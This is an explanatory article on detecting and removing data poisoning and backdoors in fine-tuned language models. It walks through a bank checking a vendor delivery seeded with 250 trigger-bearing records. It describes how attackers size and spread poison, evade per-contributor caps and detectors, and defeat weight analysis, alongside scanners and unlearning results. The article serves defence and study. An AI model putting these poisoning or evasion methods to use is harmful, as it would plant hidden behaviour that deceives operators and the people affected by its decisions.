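Signatures are most useful after somebody discovers the fraud. The vendor can't deny having supplied the files, and the bank can look up which deliveries contained the investigator's labels and which models were trained on them.

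### Signing tools and who uses them

The best-developed tools sign finished models. In April 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free model-signing program. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, had worked on it with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The format OpenSSF describes contains a list of every file with its hash, and one signature over the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so the model does not need repackaging. Suppliers can also add other information, such as which dataset they used, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

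Companies can sign models with their own keys, or through Sigstore with an online identity. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user has to enter the identity they expect and the service that vouches for it, because a stranger can also produce a valid signature under their own name. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when somebody uploads a model to a sharing site, when a team chooses it for an application, and when developers use it to build another model.

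NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue in this way. Dataset signing is less advanced. OpenSSF described it in 2025 as the next step, and a talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, showed how to extend the format to datasets so that users could find which models were trained on a poisoned one. The format already allows the bank's vendor to sign a folder of label files. In a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, Sharif has proposed using Merkle trees to attest to whole training corpora. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it is not a standard.

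A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used library, companies search these lists to see which of their programs contain it. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, also have entries for datasets. If the vendor's March labels turn out to be poisoned, the bank could search for every model whose bill lists the labels' hash. This works only if the people who built the models recorded the hash, because a vague entry such as "Web data, 2025" is of little use in the search.

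Content Credentials, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies called C2PA, is the best-known provenance system for photographs and video. A credential is signed information about a file's origin and edits, which the camera or editing program can embed in the file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply credentials to training data. A single-file dataset gets one credential containing the file's hash. A dataset of many files gets a top-level credential that lists each file as an ingredient, and each ingredient can have its own credential. Most datasets are text or binary files that can't hold an embedded credential, so the credential has to be kept separately and can get lost.

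C2PA's guidance adds that the hash can show that a poisoning attack has not modified the dataset, but this is true only of attacks made after the credential was created.

### Missing and wrong licences

Few datasets come with a record as complete as the one in the first table. The best evidence of this concerns licences, which state how a dataset's owner allows others to use it. Wrong licences show how poorly even basic information is preserved when datasets are copied, although they don't poison the data.

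*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models. It compared the licences listed on three popular hosting sites with those stated by the datasets' authors. The sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the researchers searched the original papers and repositories by hand, the figure fell to about 30%, so more than half of the missing licences existed but were not listed on the sites.

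They also report that the sites were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases, but this includes datasets for which a site listed no licence at all. The detailed figures separate the two kinds of error. Authors had limited 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, and the sites described those 432 as follows:

| Site | Open to commercial use | No licence listed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
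| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Omissions were therefore much more common than false statements, though on Hugging Face more than a quarter of the restricted datasets appeared to be free for commercial use. The researchers think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. The count of restricted datasets is debatable because it includes datasets containing text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using that text to build competing models, but they may not bind people who received it from someone else.

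In a follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced the data in 3,916 datasets one step further back, to the websites and models it came from. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% came at least partly from a source with some such restriction. Dataset compilers often attached a licence that the sources did not permit, and consumers who read only that licence could not tell.

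The follow-up also found that ChatGPT had produced 15% of the synthetic datasets, more than any other model, and that the datasets' documentation did not specify which version. The version is one of the most important facts for a buyer worried about subliminal learning, because hidden preferences pass mainly between models with the same starting point.

Both audits covered public datasets, mostly popular ones. A bank that buys data under contract can demand better records and refuse any delivery that lacks them.

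### Advice from the security agencies

On 22 May 2025, CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, announced joint guidance from NSA and its partners on securing AI data (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). CISA encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance, which creates no legal duty.

Besides hashes and signatures, NSA suggests that consumers require dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, the bank's honest vendor could sign it in good faith while the corrupt investigator was still at work. A more useful certificate would list the tests the vendor ran and their results. NSA asks developers of large models to provide this kind of evidence about their filters if they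 can.

NSA advises adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This can work against poison that lowers general quality or shifts a preference, but the 250-document result later showed that it does not work against a simple backdoor.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this advice into law, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness and those used in medical devices. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's fraud classifier is probably not high-risk, but a model that scored loan applicants would be.

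Article 10 of the Act covers data governance. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for collecting data, establishing "the origin of data", and labelling and cleaning it. They must also examine the data for bias and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A provenance record would be a natural way to show compliance on origin, but the article does not require hashes or signatures, and it does not mention poisoning.

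Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that, under Article 15(5) of the Act, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, and developers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and several other attacks. The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". In their reading, a system need not withstand every attack, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

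Article 15(4) separately covers accidental errors and faults, and says systems should be "as resilient as possible" to them. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard is slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks, perhaps because developers have more control over accidents. The distinction is hard to apply to data, because it may not be clear from a file alone whether someone changed it carelessly or for a bribe. It is also debatable whether the corrupt investigator counts as an unauthorised third party, since the vendor authorised that person to write labels.

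Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that were supposed to spell out the requirements were late. These are the dates as of December 2026:

| Duty | Who has to comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already applies; enforcement possible since 2 August 2026 |
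| Public summary of training content | Developers of older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | Developers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | Developers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that introduced its loan model in November 2027 might therefore not have to comply for years. Under the omnibus, a system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as satisfying the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions in that act.

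The EU AI Act covers poisoning of large language models in less detail. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity only for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training computation exceeds a set threshold. It does not mention poisoning, but Nolte and colleagues infer that adequate cybersecurity includes protection against it. They find no requirement that these models withstand accidental problems such as drift.

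All developers of general-purpose models must, however, publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form covering public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

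In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that their search had found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several had released updated models by then. Enforcement could not begin for almost another seven months, so developers risked little by waiting.

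Even a careful summary would do little against poisoning, because the Act calls for broad scope instead of technical detail. A reader might learn that a model had trained on Wikipedia, but would need the snapshot's date and hash to find out whether that snapshot contained a particular malicious edit.

### Whether provenance can work on the open web

Signatures suit a bank with one vendor, but critics of provenance as a general defence point out that a web crawl has millions of producers, and hardly any of them sign anything. A developer who accepted only signed pages would lose nearly all of the web. The signed pages would not necessarily be better, because keys are free and each of the Pravda network's 150 sites could have one. Tracing sources by hand is also too slow, since it took a team of lawyers and researchers to trace fewer than 2,000 datasets.

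Supporters reply that a consumer can keep a useful record without help from producers. A crawler can log which address it contacted, when, and which bytes came back, and the developer can record which programs later changed the text. That is enough for the developer to give trusted sources more weight and limit how much any one source supplies.

How much a per-domain limit helps depends on the attack. If a developer building a corpus of 11 trillion tokens takes at most a million from any one domain, protesters who want faulty code to make up 0.1% of the corpus would need 11 billion tokens, and so would have to control 11,000 domains. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, which a single domain could supply. A cap of ten documents per domain would force that attacker to use 25 domains, which is still cheap, and would remove most of the text from every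 large legitimate website.

Large sites such as Wikipedia would need an exemption from either cap, even though anyone can edit Wikipedia. Developers who repeat a trusted source several times during training also repeat any poison in it. Better limits are possible if the extraction program records which text came from comments. The developer can then cap comments separately and keep the articles above them, which would block much of the route that Graf and colleagues measured.

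The NSA calls judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", and prefers agreement among many sites. But judging whether those sites are independent also depends on their provenance. Registration dates, shared servers and identical text can give some clues, probably enough to catch a network that publishes the same article in dozens of places on the same day, but not someone who buys 25 unrelated old domains.

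## Checking one supplied dataset, step by step

Suppose the bank buys a million example records every quarter to fine-tune the assistant that drafts its case notes. Each record describes a merchant, lists some payments, and ends with a sample note that recommends closing the case or investigating it. The vendor pays freelancers to write the records. This quarter, a fraud ring wrote 250 of them. All 250 mention a particular courier company and recommend closing the case, so that the assistant will learn to clear any merchant whose file mentions that courier.

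The ring controls only 0.025% of the delivery, but that is probably enough to plant a backdoor, since 50 to 90 poisoned examples could plant one in GPT-3.5 Turbo even in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 records.

### Freezing the delivery and opening it safely

The team first makes a frozen, hashed copy of the delivery, so that nobody can swap a file unnoticed before the training run. It also checks the vendor's signed manifest. The 250 records pass this check because the ring wrote them before the vendor signed the manifest.

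The next risk is opening the files, because some formats can run code. Python programmers often save models and data with a module called pickle, and a pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads it. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious model files of this type on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Other downloads include a script that the user has to run, and the script can do anything the user can.

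HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) documents a case from May 2026. Somebody copied the description of a real OpenAI privacy tool almost word for word, published it under a similar name, and added an instruction to run a loading script. The script printed fake training output as a distraction while it fetched a command from a public website and ran it out of sight, using a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. On Windows computers, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

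The page topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to trust a download. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* says anyone who ran the script on Windows should treat the computer as infected.

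Hashing the files would not have exposed the attack, because the harmful command was on another server, where the attacker could change it at any time. Running the script on a computer without internet access would have prevented the theft, but the script would have looked harmless because it ignored its own errors. A test run with no visible problems therefore does not show that the script is safe to run elsewhere.

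The bank's team opens the delivery on a temporary machine that has no passwords and no network connection. It refuses pickle files and loading scripts, and asks the vendor for plain text. The team's own small program reads the text and writes out the declared fields. The training job will use only that output, so the team hashes it too. The poisoned records pass this step as well, because they are ordinary text.

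### Rules for single records, and quarantine

The program that extracts the fields also checks each record against a schema. Every record needs a contributor's identifier, a date, at least one payment, a note, and a recommendation of either "close" or "investigate". This check catches renamed fields and half-written records, and rejects undeclared fields, such as a line of instructions that the training program might otherwise include. The ring's records have the right fields, so they pass.

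Bounds checks come next. They confirm, for example, that a note has between 30 and 600 words and that no payment date is in the future. Rules that compare fields are often more useful. The amounts in the note should match the listed payments, and the note should be in the language the record declares. The language rule would catch a backdoor that switches from English to German. The bank's policy also sends any merchant with more than three disputed payments to an investigator. A poisoned record that recommends closing such a case breaks this rule, so the ring has to write about borderline merchants, where closing the case is defensible. In this example, the ring does so, and all 250 records pass.

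Records that fail go into *quarantine*, a separate store that the training job can't read. The team keeps each one with its contributor's identifier and the rule it broke, because twenty rejected records may show a pattern that one does not. Some will be good records that broke a badly written rule, and these can return once the team has corrected the rule. Quarantine needs an owner and a deadline for review, or the records in it are in effect deleted. It also needs a limit, perhaps 2% of the delivery, above which the team holds back everything and calls the vendor.

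### Comparing sources and capping them

The team then compares the delivery with the last one it accepted. Across the whole million, 250 records are far too few to trigger the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but they may be visible in a smaller group. Suppose the vendor has 100,000 contributors with ten records each. Ten records are too few to test, so the team groups contributors by the week they joined, giving 200 groups of 5,000 records. If the ring opened all its accounts in one week, its 250 records make up 5% of that group and can produce a gap of up to 0.05. In a group of 5,000, the test can detect a gap of about 0.027, or 0.042 after a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups. It would detect the ring if the ring's records all lay at one end of some measurement, such as the longest notes. It would miss them if the ring matched the usual lengths and amounts, or opened its accounts over several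 months.

Every contributor has ten records because the bank's contract sets a cap of ten. The cap forces the ring to use 25 accounts to supply 250 poisoned records, which one person could otherwise write alone. Five to nine accounts might be enough if 50 to 90 examples can plant the backdoor. The cap belongs in the contract because imposing it after delivery could mean discarding much of the data. If 5,000 contributors had each written 100 records, they would have supplied half the delivery, and applying a cap of ten would have discarded 450,000 records.

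The effectiveness of a per-contributor cap depends on the vendor's identity checks. If opening an account requires only an email address, one person can open 25 in an afternoon. The vendor can make this harder by verifying identity documents and refusing to pay several contributors through one bank account. Suppose the ring has recruited 25 real people, and all 250 records are still in the delivery.

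### What a content detector leaves behind

The team now runs a detector, a program that scores each record for signs of poison. Suppose it catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It sounds excellent, but the delivery contains 999,750 clean records, and 1% of them is almost 10,000. The table compares this with a case where the detector catches only 30% of the poison because the ring's method is new to it:

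| | Catches 99% of the poison | Catches 30% of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records flagged | about 248 | 75 |
| Clean records flagged | about 9,998 | about 9,998 |
| Poisoned share of all flagged records | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Poisoned records left in the delivery | two or three | 175 |

The good detector flags about 10,250 records. At two minutes each, one person would need just over nine weeks to read them all, and would find one poisoned record in every 41. Discarding them all takes less work, removes 1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned records, far fewer than a backdoor has needed in experiments.

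Somebody should read a random sample of about 200 flagged records before the team discards them all. The sample would contain about five of the ring's records, and five notes that mention the same courier might be enough to reveal the trigger. The team could then search all million records for that name. The sample would also show whether the clean records in it have something in common. If the detector mostly flags notes by people writing in a second language, discarding them would make the assistant worse at handling cases written that way.

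With the weak detector, discarding the flagged records leaves 175 poisoned ones, about twice the largest number needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team wouldn't notice the problem from the number of flagged records, because it falls only from about 10,250 to about 10,070, and the number of false alarms can easily vary by 100 or 200 from one delivery to the next.

The 30% figure is hypothetical, but published results are often worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned fine-tuning records that read like ordinary answers. Most configurations caught none of them. The best missed more than half and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. *Train in Vain* (2026) tested detectors on poisoned programming examples.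 A standard security scanner raised the same alerts on clean and poisoned code. A classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, had no useful threshold, because those that caught more poison also flagged the clean code.

The team can estimate its detector's catch rate by planting its own harmless poisoned records and counting how many the detector flags. This estimate covers only the types of poison the team has thought of.

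Buying less data also reduces the number of poisoned records. A random sample of 100,000 from the million records would contain about 25 of the ring's records, fewer than the weak detector leaves in the full set. Many fine-tuning projects don't need a million examples.

### Scanning a trial model

The team fine-tunes a trial copy of the assistant on the accepted records and keeps it away from real cases. The team first runs ordinary accuracy tests, which catch mistakes such as thousands of notes paired with the wrong payments. These tests won't reveal the backdoor unless a test case mentions the courier, so the team also needs tools that search for hidden behaviour.

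Microsoft researchers published one such tool, a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the discovery that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets it write freely under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
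2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each string before some ordinary questions and scores what happens inside the model. A real trigger receives little attention from the words of the question that follows it, and it makes the model's next words more predictable and different from its usual ones.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers sharply.

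The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no alarm on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty. A false alarm would do little harm here, however, because the scanner also provides a string that the team can test directly.

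If the bank thought there was a 2% chance that the delivery contained a backdoor, a clean scan would lower this to about 0.25%, provided the trigger was like those in the experiments. The scanner is designed for fixed strings, such as a courier's name, so it has a good chance of finding this trigger. The chance would be much lower if the ring had used a type of situation instead, such as a merchant that had recently moved premises. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a Harry Potter backdoor that depended on meaning instead of an exact phrase, and only one of 512 free-running outputs was related to it.

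*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that checks a suspect model without running it. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference responds to each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Fine-tuned copies of a model tend to amplify some of the same words, so the method compares each score with those from at least five clean copies. On two small models, the top-ranked word piece was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings, but flagged none of them after a correction for the overall size of the change in parameters.

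An attacker who controls training can defeat the method by penalising the signal it detects, and the backdoor still works every time. The fraud ring can't do this because the bank runs the training. Model size is a bigger obstacle for the bank, since the largest model tested had about half a billion parameters. Khilar also quotes the conclusion of TrojAI, a US government research programme, that weight analysis becomes much less reliable on large, complex models.

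Some poison has no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert a chosen name or sentence whenever they perform one kind of task, such as writing a verse. Its audit gives the original and the fine-tuned model the same prompts from 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The audit identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the misses were attacks that had barely worked, and among the 53 successful attacks it identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

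Limiting the search to three tasks matters because of the same base-rate problem as with single records. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But a short list can omit the poisoned task. When the ordinary training data came from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit found the right task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight, and needed a list of ten to find eight again. A million varied case notes would probably need a longer list too.

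A buyer who can only send questions to a finished model has weaker tools. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding models' answers back to them as new questions and watching for sudden changes. Across six backdoored models, 2.16% of rounds set off the trigger, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same question. Neither method found anything on one of the six. The feedback method raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models.

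| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors or poison found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Its parameters, the original model and clean copies | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers and word probabilities from both models | 56 of 108 models | 1 of 30 clean models |
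| Feeding answers back | Answers only | Trigger set off in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |

These rates come from different models and attacks, so they don't rank the methods. Most also come from models with a much larger share of poison than 0.025%. The smallest share in the study by Sun and colleagues, for example, was 1%. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) also tested larger shares. Its comparison of models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning separated clean from contaminated models perfectly at 1% contamination, while tests of the models' answers detected nothing below 7.5%. Whether the comparison would work at 0.025% is unknown.

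### Checking answers against known facts

A team can also check the model's answers for errors, whatever their cause. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, an open collection of training text, by inserting false medical articles written by AI. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been trained on the false articles. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful output at 4.8%.

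The researchers then compared the models' statements with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. The method runs on ordinary computers and works with any model because it checks only the text.

Checking data against a database tests only the kinds of facts that the database covers. The bank could compare founding dates and addresses in the assistant's notes with the official company register, which would expose a note containing an invented long trading history. But the courier backdoor might produce notes in which every fact is true and only the recommendation is wrong, and those would pass.

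### Release and records

If the trial model passes, the bank releases the dataset in stages, as it would any other new data. The backdoor stays hidden until the ring opens an account for a merchant whose file mentions the courier.

Random audits are a better test at this stage. Suppose the bank sends 5% of the cases that the assistant recommends closing to an investigator who doesn't see the recommendation. If the ring uses the trigger on 50 cases, there is a 92% chance that at least one is audited (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The investigator still has to recognise the fraud, but has no reassuring note to rely on.

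The team also records which delivery trained which model, along with the original model and the version of each rule. The record doesn't prevent attacks, but if an auditor later notices that several fraudulent merchants used the same courier, the team can find the 25 accounts that wrote about the courier and every model trained on what they wrote.

### Removing poison after training

The surest repair is to fine-tune the original model again without the poisoned records. This costs as much as the first fine-tuning run, which the bank can usually afford. Repair costs far more for a developer whose model was poisoned during pretraining.

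Retraining works only if the team has found nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that, in experiments where an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records did not remove the damage. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the trigger again from the remaining poison. In the bank's delivery, finding 80% would leave 50 records, which may be enough to plant the trigger again. The team should therefore remove everything that the 25 accounts wrote in this and earlier deliveries, including records that look harmless.

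*Unlearning* is the cheaper alternative. It adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favourable conditions, with a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining. In one experiment, 750 poisoned images had lowered a classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 81.7%:

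| Treatment | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% |
| SCRUB, a method in which the model learns from its earlier version | 85.5% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 49.9% |
| Training the model to get the poisoned images wrong | 10% (guessing) |

Further training on clean data looks good here, but this attack only lowered general accuracy. The same method usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. Pawelczyk and colleagues found two likely reasons in simpler models. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing the change takes more computing. They also move the parameters in directions that clean records hardly affect, so more clean training doesn't reverse that movement. The courier backdoor would probably be hard to remove for the second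 reason, since few clean records mention the courier.

The bank should compare the repaired assistant's notes on the same cases with and without the courier's name, and investigate any difference. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that training a language model away from the answers in poisoned examples often leaves the trigger active with a different result. The usual tests miss this because they count only the original bad answer.

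In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the bad records removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. Retraining could not do that. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that making a language model forget one known trigger can also suppress others that nobody has found. But *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that success varied greatly with the type of poisoning and its settings, so a team can't assume that a method that worked on one attack will work on another.

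Unlearning may be a useful stopgap while the bank retrains, but going back to the previous assistant is safer if that version was not trained on the ring's records.

### Which check stops which threat

The entries for poison in this table assume an attacker who writes ordinary-looking records and knows roughly what the bank checks:

| Check | Accidental error | File that runs code | File changed after testing | 250 poisoned records from one account | The same 250 from 25 accounts | Slant in the whole delivery |
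|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy and hash | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opening files in isolation | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Schema | Often | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bounds and cross-field rules | Often | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Comparison by source | Often | No | No | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Cap of ten records per source | Rarely | No | No | Yes, leaves at most ten | No | No |
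| Content detector | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Tests of a trial model | Often | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Comparing answers with known facts | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Staged release with random audits | Often | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
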